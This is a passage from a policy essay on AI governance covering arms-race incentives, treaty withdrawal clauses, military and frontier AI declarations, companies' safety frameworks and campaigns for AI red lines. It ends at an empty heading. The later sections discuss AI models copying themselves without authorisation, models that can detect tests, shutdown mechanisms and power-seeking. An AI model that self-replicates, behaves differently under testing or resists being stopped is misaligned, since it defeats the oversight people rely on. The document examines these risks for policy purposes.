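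This result depends on the assumptions that the rival's decision is fixed and that the winner gets almost all of the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the first, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a state that holds back may keep its rival from starting, and its choice would then affect the danger. If the second assumption is wrong and the loser would still share in the benefits, racing alone is worth less, and a smaller danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

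The subject of a warning probably matters as much as how alarming it is. The 1939 letter warned about a rival's bomb, while the strontium studies showed what governments were doing to their own people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices in a simplified game to falling behind. Developing unsafely earns more points in every round. Without any risk, two players who always develop unsafely finish with 68 points each, compared with 59 if they always play safe. Racing becomes collectively harmful only once the accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13% (1 − 59/68). The experiment is far simpler than a contest between governments, but it suggests that reports of a rival's lead are more likely to encourage recklessness than reports of accidents at home. The Hugging Face incident could serve as either kind of warning,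 because it also showed how capable the agents were.

### Staying in an agreement

States that have agreed to restrain themselves may later change their minds. Finke examined the exit clauses of arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly deal with individual states that want to leave early. None specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

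| Agreement | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003; many parties do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty has since expired |
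| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

A notice period reduces the gain from leaving an agreement. In the original game without shared danger, a state that secretly starts racing goes from 3 points to 4. If it has to announce its departure and its rival can start racing at the same time, it goes from 3 points to 2, so it has no reason to leave. A notice period therefore helps even governments that do not believe in the danger. It works only if the rival can start racing again as quickly and inspectors would detect a state that began early.

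Threats from outside a treaty can still make leaving it worthwhile. President George W. Bush justified withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly by the danger of missile attacks from terrorists and "rogue" states, which the treaty did not bind. Finke expects a similar problem with AI if a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up with its members. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than in most treaties and roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

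Finke would also have the agreement end after five years unless its parties renew it. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. A government that expects a lawful way out has less reason to break the rules or leave early, and five years of restraint might show which safety research helps. But AI companies that expected the limits to end could spend the last year preparing to race. The conditions could also be manipulated. If the parties agreed to relax the limits after a period without serious incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one.

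Finke thinks that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent, but a successful agreement might make them less apparent. Scientists can measure the recovery of the ozone layer, so parties to the Montreal Protocol can see what their restraint achieves. If an AI agreement prevented a catastrophe, its parties would see only that none had happened, just as they would if the danger had never been real. A government that joined believing in a 10% risk might then lower its estimate after several quiet years and decide to race.

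## Political declarations and voluntary commitments

Most of what governments and companies have agreed about AI so far is not legally binding. Since 2019 they have produced ten prominent texts of this kind, five on military AI and five on AI in general. A state can abandon a political declaration immediately, whereas it usually has to give notice and wait before leaving a treaty. Supporters of soft law expect it to develop into binding rules over time, while critics suspect that governments sign declarations to avoid treaties.

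### How a non-binding text can matter

A declaration gives people a standard to hold a government to. If a defence minister has promised to test AI systems before soldiers use them, members of parliament can ask about the tests, and officials who want more testing can cite the promise to colleagues who want to save money. The minister can still ignore them, but doing so would cause some embarrassment.

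Voluntary arrangements can also get officials used to reporting. Under a scheme that began in 1989, governments told one another which hazardous chemicals they would no longer import, and exporting countries agreed to respect those decisions. In 1998 governments made the scheme binding in the Rotterdam Convention. By then many countries had officials who handled these notices, so the treaty added little to their work.

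Soft law sometimes mainly supplies wording for a later treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not announce for two days, persuaded governments to adopt a binding convention. They did so within five months, saving time by drawing on the guidelines to write it.

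Chesterman bases a broader argument on human rights, where governments deliberately began with commitments that required little but that many states could accept. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it took effect 28 years later, in 1976. Frontier AI would change radically during a delay that long.

A declaration can also reduce pressure for a treaty, because governments that sign the declaration can say they have acted. The United States has offered non-binding measures on autonomous weapons as an alternative to a treaty rather than a step towards one. In December 2021, when other countries wanted negotiations, it proposed a non-binding code of conduct, and in November 2026 it requested a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

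### Five texts on military AI

The GGE produced the eleven guiding principles of 2019. The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other states to endorse it. The other three texts came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

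| Text | Who accepted it | Main content | Outside checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | All CCW parties, by consensus | Humanitarian law applies; people remain responsible; states review new weapons | None | No negotiations in 2021; more detailed elements in 2026 |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 47 states at first, 58 by the end of 2024; not China, Russia or India | Legal reviews, senior oversight, training, testing, the ability to switch systems off | None | Three working groups |
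| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Between 50 and 60 states, including China and the United States | People remain responsible; states should write national strategies | None | An expert commission and two more summits |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | 61 states, including the United States but not China | As in The Hague, plus human control over nuclear decisions | None | Two UN resolutions on military AI |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 states on the day, 45 later; neither China nor the United States | Risk assessments, audit trails, incident reports, crisis communication | None | No fourth summit announced by late February |

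States agreed easily on the guiding principles because most of them restate existing law or describe aims nobody opposes. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) list two as settled in the GGE: humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Neither principle specifies how much control a commander must keep over a loitering munition.

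The Political Declaration is more practical, but the United States, which wrote it, had to change little to follow it. The Pentagon had revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a month before the United States launched the declaration, and both documents call for senior review and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Any effect is therefore more likely to be found in the other states that signed. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that these states met in March 2024 and set up working groups to put the declaration into practice. But the declaration doesn't require them to report their changes publicly, so outsiders can rarely trace a new national policy to it.

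The three REAIM texts became steadily more specific. In The Hague, REAIM (2023) mostly recorded what participants recognised or acknowledged, including that they could not fully foresee the consequences of military AI. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Seoul text, adds that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines", which closely follows one of the guiding principles. The document from A Coruña, in Spain, covers routine military practice, recommending that armed forces train operators before they use a system, keep records throughout its life and name an official responsible for AI. It also warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might outpace methods of testing. But its wording is cautious. States are to "consider" risk assessments, and to share information on their policies only where this is consistent with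 national security.

Even so, support fell between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), 61 of the 96 countries at Seoul signed, or 64%. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 signed on the day, or 41%. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, equal to 53% of the number that attended, so the drop was smaller than the first reports suggested. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty, are not on the list. Finland, the fifth, is on it, as is Ukraine, so fear of Russia alone does not explain who stayed out.

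Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in the same report (The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*) that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did. Delegates also blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. At least one country probably declined to sign because of the change of American administration, regardless of what the text contained.

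### A sentence on nuclear weapons

Wording can move from one declaration to another without gaining any force. The American draft of the Political Declaration in February 2023 included a promise to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States removed that sentence before other states endorsed the final version in November. Almost the same sentence appeared in the Seoul text in 2024.

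The following year, an expert commission set up at the first REAIM summit recommended making the promise legally binding. The A Coruña text omits the promise. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds this unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Yet the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed human control over nuclear use when they met in November 2024. The states that supported the idea in general were evidently unwilling to let a larger group write the terms.

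The commission's proposals for a permanent forum and a central network of experts also disappeared, which RSIS attributes to the cost of running them. Without a permanent body, nobody is responsible for asking signatories what they have done.

### Who would do the checking

None of the five military texts provides for inspectors or a review of each state's performance. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives some idea of how officials view outside checks. At consultations in five regions, UNIDIR ran an exercise in which state delegates and a few other experts played officials with two months to buy three AI systems during a growing conflict: an electronic warfare system, a swarm of surveillance drones and software to support commanders' decisions. For each system, every participant chose three safeguards from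 a list of ten.

Participants favored reliability and access to information from before deployment. They also favored repeated legal reviews for the decision software, which could influence whom an army attacked. Regular audits by an independent third party ranked low for all three systems in every region. Participants saw that auditors could supply expertise their governments lacked and reassure the public, but they worried about protecting secrets. Some suggested vetting the auditors carefully or giving the task to a parliamentary body.

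The votes are not official positions, and a low rank on a list of ten does not mean outright opposition. The short deadline also favoured safeguards that help an army quickly. But procurement officers often work under such deadlines, and these participants were considering auditors hired by their own governments. They would presumably have liked foreign inspectors even less.

The military declarations have been more successful at getting states to discuss military AI regularly. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject from the REAIM summits to the General Assembly, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 states replied, compared with 73 in an earlier exercise on autonomous weapons. A second resolution, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, arranged three days of informal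 exchanges in Geneva for the following June. The United States voted against it. More states now have a written position on military AI than in 2023, but neither the declarations nor the resolutions bind them.

### Five texts on frontier AI

Four of the five frontier texts come from the series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park, and the White House produced the fifth. The series' Seoul meeting, in May 2024, was separate from the military summit held there that September.

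| Text | Who accepted it | Main content | Outside checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm; governments will cooperate on research | None | AI safety institutes, an international scientific report, more summits |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20; not DeepSeek or Alibaba | Publish a safety framework; do not build or release a model whose risks exceed its limits | No common body | Twelve frameworks within a year; laws with similar duties |
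| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India; not Britain or the United States | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | None | Another summit, in India |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including China, Russia and the United States | Secure, trustworthy AI with widely shared benefits | None | Several voluntary initiatives |
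| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a board committee, an external auditor | Auditors, without legal force | A promise to appoint an overseer |

The governments' texts attracted more signatures as they became vaguer. At Bletchley, 28 countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The New Delhi text has three times as many signatories but no concrete commitments, according to AFP (2026). ThePrint (2026) reports 88 countries, but that figure appears to include the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The texts from the REAIM summits, by contrast, lost support as they became more detailed.

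The American government's choices in February 2026 are especially useful for comparing the two series because the same administration made both. It declined to sign the practical A Coruña text on 5 February and accepted the New Delhi text about two weeks later. Part of the reason may be that the first text concerned armed forces and the second mostly did not, but the second also committed its signatories to almost nothing.

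Governments sometimes refuse a declaration because it is too weak. Natorski says the United States and Britain rejected the Paris text over the words "inclusive and sustainable". This fits the American objections, but Britain said it refused because the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

The Seoul company commitments are the most demanding of the ten texts and, unusually, companies made them directly. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted later in 2024, UN members committed to bring their digital laws into line with international law but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights, as Chesterman points out. In Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf promised to decide in advance what level of risk from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they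 could not keep its risks below that level. Each company would publish a framework describing its method before the Paris summit.

According to the Associated Press, the White House accord covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor could still expose problems that a company would prefer not to disclose, if the company gives the auditor enough access and lets it publish its findings.

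### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

Publication was the easiest promise to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit, so the commitments could have prompted at most nine of the 12. Some of those nine might have followed the leading companies anyway.

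The quality of these frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The criteria are strict for a young industry, and they measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But one common gap concerns the central Seoul promise. Companies generally did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development, so nobody can tell whether a company has reached the point where it should pause.

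Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to settle an accusation that a company has broken a voluntary commitment. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its first safety report some weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments require companies to be open about how they manage risk, but they set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, and no one has the authority to rule on what they mean.

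Several arrangements could supply independent evidence. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The following month, the presidential order on early access to frontier models gave the lead to other agencies and did not mention testing. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear how the two schemes fit together.

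The G7's reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI grew out of its 2023 Hiroshima process. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in their June declarations. Companies describe their own practices, so readers can compare what companies claim to do but cannot tell from the reports whether the claims are true.

### Promises that companies withdrew

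In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI took a similar step in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Google gave up its 2018 promise not to design AI for weapons in February 2025.

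The argument that pausing alone mostly helps a company's rivals is serious, but it also implies that a promise to pause protects the public least when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. A conditional promise could still work if every leading company made the same one and could check that the others kept it. The Seoul text provides no way to check, and each company chooses its own limits.

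Anthropic can argue that it kept its Seoul commitment to stop if risks exceeded its thresholds, because it has only revised the thresholds. The change attracted critical coverage and so seems to have hurt the company's reputation somewhat, but that risk did not stop Anthropic from making it.

### From pledge to statute

Part of the Seoul text quickly became law. California enacted its frontier AI law in September 2025, 16 months after the summit. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes comparable duties, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's 2025 code of practice calls for developers of the largest models to meet their duties under the AI Act through a written framework.

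| Seoul promise | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Binding | The code asks for a framework, with a published summary where necessary |
| Follow the framework | Binding | Binding duty to reduce serious risks; the code sets out one way to meet it |
| Set limits on intolerable risk | The company chooses its thresholds | The company sets its own criteria under the code |
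| Do not build or release beyond those limits | No general ban | Signatories of the code do not proceed while they judge the risk unacceptable |

Lawmakers found it easiest to require companies to publish safety frameworks because the leading companies already did. These companies had little to lose from a law that made their competitors do the same. Lawmakers have done much less to make promises to pause legally binding, and keeping such a promise could mean giving up a product. California's law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for about eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in it prevented the change.

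The European code is stricter about dangerous models, but signing it is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still subject to the AI Act and have to show that they comply in some other way. A state that declines to sign a REAIM text, by contrast, doesn't have to do anything in its place.

### The autonomous weapons record

The guiding principles are more than seven years old, and states still have no binding rule on autonomous weapons. The texts have since become longer and more precise, and the GGE's elements of 2026 include ideas, such as measures to exercise human control, that are only implicit in the principles. If the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce a protocol, its drafters will draw a good deal on this earlier wording.

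The same record also gives little support to the suspicion that soft law replaces treaties. Support for the General Assembly's resolutions has hardly changed since the Political Declaration and the first REAIM text appeared in 2023. If declarations had satisfied governments, demand for a treaty should have fallen. Opponents of a treaty had rejected negotiations in 2021, before either text existed. Declarations may have given them a more respectable alternative to offer, but they would probably have refused a treaty anyway.

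The Seoul promises became law faster mainly because of who had to agree. California needed only a legislative majority and the governor's signature, and the EU had already passed the law to which its code belongs. In Geneva, a majority of countries also favoured binding rules but could not adopt them over Russia's objection. Turning summit pledges on publication into law therefore depends on a legislature with authority over the companies. This is more promising for frontier AI than for weapons, since several of the leading developers are based in California. But the Justice Department has been under orders since December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, where a pledge that has become state law could lose its legal force.

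## From a weapons ban campaign to AI red lines

Campaigners who distrust voluntary pledges want states to begin with a prohibition. They usually start with something most people immediately recognise as wrong, such as a weapon that blinds people. They publicise it until ministers, manufacturers and banks don't want to be associated with it, then look for governments willing to sponsor a ban. They also have to secure the ban before many armies depend on the weapon, because governments are more willing to cancel a planned weapon than to give up one they already have.

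### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best example of this strategy succeeding inside the CCW. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC brought experts together to study the injuries and the law. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale, and Human Rights Watch had published a report on American programmes. That September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The CCW's parties adopted the protocol the following month, under the same consensus rule that later held up the talks on autonomous weapons. China, Russia and the United States have all joined the protocol, although none has joined the landmine treaty.

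Governments had little to lose from a ban on blinding lasers. Hardly any army had them in regular service, and a soldier with a rifle could already stop an enemy. Commanders also had reason to fear that cheap lasers would spread and blind their own troops. The protocol is also narrow, since armies kept their rangefinders and guidance lasers, and blinding someone with one by accident is not a breach.

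It also helped the case for banning blinding lasers that their injury was specific to the weapon. People can imagine a young soldier coming home blind and understand the reason for a ban without knowing how lasers work. But a loitering munition causes the same wounds whether a human or a machine chose the target.

### Stop Killer Robots and the two-tier approach

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began its campaign in London in April 2013. Within weeks, Pakistan became the first government to call for a ban, and by November 2018, 27 governments had done so, counting the Holy See and Palestine. In 2015, more than 1,000 AI experts signed a letter opposing an arms race in autonomous weapons. In an Ipsos poll of 26 countries in December 2018, 61% of adults opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and two-thirds of those opposed thought that letting machines kill would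 cross a moral line.

The stigma had some effect on companies. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google responded by promising not to design AI for weapons, a promise it has since withdrawn. The campaign's most lasting gain is diplomatic, as 130 governments now want a binding instrument, by its own count. But Russia, Israel and the United States opposed a pre-emptive ban from early on, and no state has yet accepted a new binding rule.

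*The Machines Aren't Waiting*, an article by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian member of the coalition, says the campaign built on the one against landmines but faced a much harder audience and issue. Autonomy is now built into sensors, drones and command networks, and few states will prohibit what they increasingly see as the future of warfare. The chance to act early has also been shrinking. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones. People chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on, it could finish the attack even if it lost contact with its operator.

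By the end of 2019 the campaign had moved from seeking a total ban to what diplomats call a two-tier approach. It called for a treaty that would prohibit some systems, such as those that target people, and regulate the rest by requiring human control. The ICRC recommended a similar division in 2021.

The change probably came about because a total ban needs a definition that covers the weapons people fear but not the guns that have protected warships for decades, and nobody had found one that governments would accept. Under a two-tier treaty, a navy can keep its guns and follow rules on their use. Project Ploughshares credits the CCW talks with spreading the view among states that both tiers are necessary, and even India has welcomed the idea.

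The campaign won this wider support, but its demand is now less simple than "ban killer robots." A two-tier treaty would ban some weapons and regulate others, so governments must agree on which weapons belong in each tier. A government can now endorse this structure and then argue that its own systems should be regulated rather than banned.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines applied the same strategy to AI in general. It opened on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. According to its launch announcement, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the call with 20 partner organisations.

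More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, and by July 2026 there were over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Unusually for a disarmament campaign, some signatories work for the companies it wants to restrain, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Several leading Chinese researchers and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed.

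The organisers deliberately endorse no particular prohibition and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. They do give examples, which they divide into uses of AI and behaviours of AI systems:

- The uses are control of nuclear launch, lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, undisclosed impersonation of humans, abuse or manipulation of children, and mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts.
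- The behaviours are uncontrolled cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without permission, and operation that people cannot immediately stop.

The Geneva talks had already spent a decade on one of these examples. The organisers nevertheless call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. In support, they report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. That is some evidence of agreement about which dangers matter, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour having some. Agreeing on a topic, as governments in Geneva did in 2013, is also much easier than agreeing on a rule.

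The campaign's timetable was also more modest than its headline. The campaign suggested that states endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, define them at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and by December either pass a resolution inviting negotiations or issue a joint statement launching them. Completing every step would have started negotiations but would not have produced enforceable prohibitions.

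### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments took none of these steps. The New Delhi summit ended without concrete commitments. The Global Dialogue was for discussing how to set rules rather than making a treaty, according to The Straits Times' *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up*.

At that meeting UN Secretary-General Guterres listed "red lines" as one of four priorities. The campaign could fairly welcome his use of its phrase, but he meant something different by it. Under that heading he said that AI must not entrench discrimination, and that in courts, hospitals and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He did not mention the Global Call, self-replication or nuclear launch. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings,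 recorded the priority as "red lines", while Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) recorded it as "human rights", which is closer to what he said.

Elsewhere in the speech, Guterres made two appeals that were closer to the campaign's examples. He called for international law to ban killer robots, and he asked companies to pledge that their systems would never generate sexual images of children.

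On 9 November nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). In it, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training. This resembles the campaign's red line on systems that people cannot stop. But the commitment is weaker than a prohibition on building any system whose shutdown mechanism might fail, and the declaration prohibits nothing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

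Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres's target date for the framework falls almost a year after the weapons ban campaign's deadline.

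The Barbados summit also showed why a coalition may be harder to build this time. Participants wanted shared regional pools of AI chips as well as protection from risk. The governments that first supported a ban on autonomous weapons were mostly in developing countries, where, as one diplomat observed, others would probably test and use the weapons. But many of these governments want frontier AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact of 2024. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she told Goldberg that some developing countries had asked during those talks whether "safety" was a way of denying them the technology. She now sees growing agreement that states should discuss AI safety. A campaign for red lines will probably have to offer these countries some access to AI in return for their support, which the campaign against killer robots never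 had to do.

### Three candidate lines

The ban on blinding lasers suggests that a prohibition is easier to adopt when its wording is clear, powerful states give up little, and people can picture the victims. Whether outsiders can check compliance also matters, though the protocol shows that states will sometimes agree to a ban without such checks. The Global Call's examples of red lines differ considerably in all four respects.

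A ban on **AI control of nuclear launch** is clear if it means that a machine may not give the order to fire. The campaign's example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which are harder to define. Suppose an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president with eight minutes to decide approves it. A human made the decision, but with little chance to question the advice. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. A rule that protected this kind of human judgment would have to cover warning systems as well as launch orders.

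Outsiders could hardly verify a rule that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, since no nuclear power will open its command system to inspectors. But leaders want to keep this decision for themselves, so they would give up little by accepting the rule, and the American and Chinese presidents have already affirmed it in principle. Handing the decision to AI has not yet harmed anyone, but the potential harm is easy to imagine.

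Self-replication is harder to define than it sounds. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by supporters on the OECD's AI policy site, uses it as an example of a line that is easier to draw than one against "power-seeking". A model that copies itself to a stranger's server has plainly crossed the line. But an agent that starts ten copies of itself to divide up a job is also replicating, usually with its operator's blanket permission. The campaign's wording would also prohibit systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation. Because copying a model only requires copying files, this could cover any skilled agent that has access to its own weights.

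Developers can test in a closed environment whether a model will copy itself, but some models can detect tests. Once a model has copied itself, there is little to inspect. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer a 200-gigabyte model in under three minutes. The effect of a ban on companies would depend on its wording. A careful company would have to change little under a ban on unauthorised copying, but a ban on the capability could remove its most useful agents from the market. So far, there is no known case of a person being harmed because a model copied itself.

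**Undisclosed impersonation** is the easiest of the three, because a company that runs a chatbot can say that it is one. Harder cases include an email that a machine writes and a person sends, or a novelist who asks a model to play a character. The EU AI Act already requires companies to design such systems so that people know they are talking to a machine, and since 2019 California has banned the use of undisclosed bots to sell things or sway votes. Anyone can check a public service by talking to it. If a chatbot hid that it was a machine in 1% of conversations, 300 test conversations would have a 95% chance of revealing this (1 − 0.99^300). The victims include people cheated with cloned voices and children deceived by machines posing as friends. Criminals who run their own models would ignore the rule, so it would mainly bind businesses.

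| Line | Clarity | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to leading states | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | High | Only partly | Low | Easy to picture |
| AI control of nuclear launch | High for the order, low for advice and warnings | Hardly | Low | None yet; potentially millions |
| Self-replication | High for an escape, low for routine copying | In tests, but poorly afterwards | Low for unauthorised copying, high for the capability | Nobody in particular |
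| Undisclosed impersonation | High for chatbots | Easily, for public services | Low | Many, including children |

A ban on impersonation does best on these tests but would do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophes that the Global Call warns about. The nuclear line is most like the ban on blinding lasers, because governments would be giving up something they do not want. A ban on self-replication bears most directly on loss of control, but it has much the same problems as a ban on autonomous weapons: it concerns what software does, the useful and dangerous versions look alike, and the states that would have to accept the rule have the most to lose. States may well adopt the first two and call the result an agreement on red lines. Such an agreement would be worth having, but it would leave frontier developers nearly as free as before.

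### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, a month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose only demand, as quoted by CyberScoop, was "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 700 people signed at first, from Hinton and Bengio, who had also signed the Global Call, to Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

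The superintelligence statement follows the killer robots campaign more closely than the Global Call does. It asks for a ban on one frightening technology before that technology exists. The Global Call asks for a list of prohibitions without settling what goes on it, and also covers harms that people already suffer. A single demand is easier to remember and to turn into a bill. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did the same in the United States.

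Sobel's bill shows how hard it is to turn the demand into law. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, the bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". Unlike a comparison with human abilities, this definition describes the danger itself. But under the word "could", a regulator would have to predict what an unbuilt system might do, and no laboratory can safely test whether a finished one could overthrow a government. The statement's conditions for lifting the ban are also open to dispute. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so a ban that lasts until they reach a consensus might last indefinitely. Some signatories would be content with that, but companies and governments would see it as a permanent ban.

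An earlier campaign by the same institute gives little reason to expect voluntary compliance. In a March 2023 letter, the institute asked companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months. None of the major companies did so, according to CBS News, and Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was founding his own AI company at the time.

### The reply to the charge of vagueness

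Supporters of red lines accept that a prohibition nobody can define is useless. The essay on the OECD site proposes that negotiators first describe definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable behaviour, then use particular cases to narrow the grey area between them. For power-seeking, it suggests prohibiting any action that leaves an AI system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

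Courts do something similar with words such as "negligence", so the method is sensible, but the example is much too broad. An assistant also increases its capability to achieve goals when it rents a faster server at its user's request or learns a new programming language. Courts can deal with such cases because a judge decides each one and later judges follow the decision. In Geneva, nobody could overrule a delegation that read a word differently. The method would work best if the treaty created a body that could settle disputed cases, and the Global Call proposes an independent body to oversee any treaty.

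The organisers can also reply that a campaign does not have to draft the law. Campaigners against landmines left the definition of a mine to diplomats. That worked because everyone had much the same object in mind, whereas people agree less on what "self-replication" means.

The essay proposes that once negotiators have agreed on a red line, developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross it. It acknowledges that the answer to whether developers can do this for many current language models is "probably they cannot". Nobody fully understands how the models work, and users keep finding instructions that get around their safeguards. Supporters see this as a reason for the rule. Nuclear regulators require proof that a reactor is safe even if the applicant does not yet know how to build one that safe, and supporters think AI companies should meet a similar standard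 or redesign their systems.

This is a coherent position, but it makes red lines harder to accept. Even a prohibition on helping terrorists make biological weapons, which sounds impossible for any government to oppose, might take every leading model off the market if developers had to prove before selling a model that no user could ever extract such help. Governments that support the prohibition may therefore fight over the standard of proof, much as supporters of "human control" disagreed about how much control they meant. A softer standard, such as passing a set of tests, would be easier to accept but would let some dangerous systems through.

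### Red lines without verification

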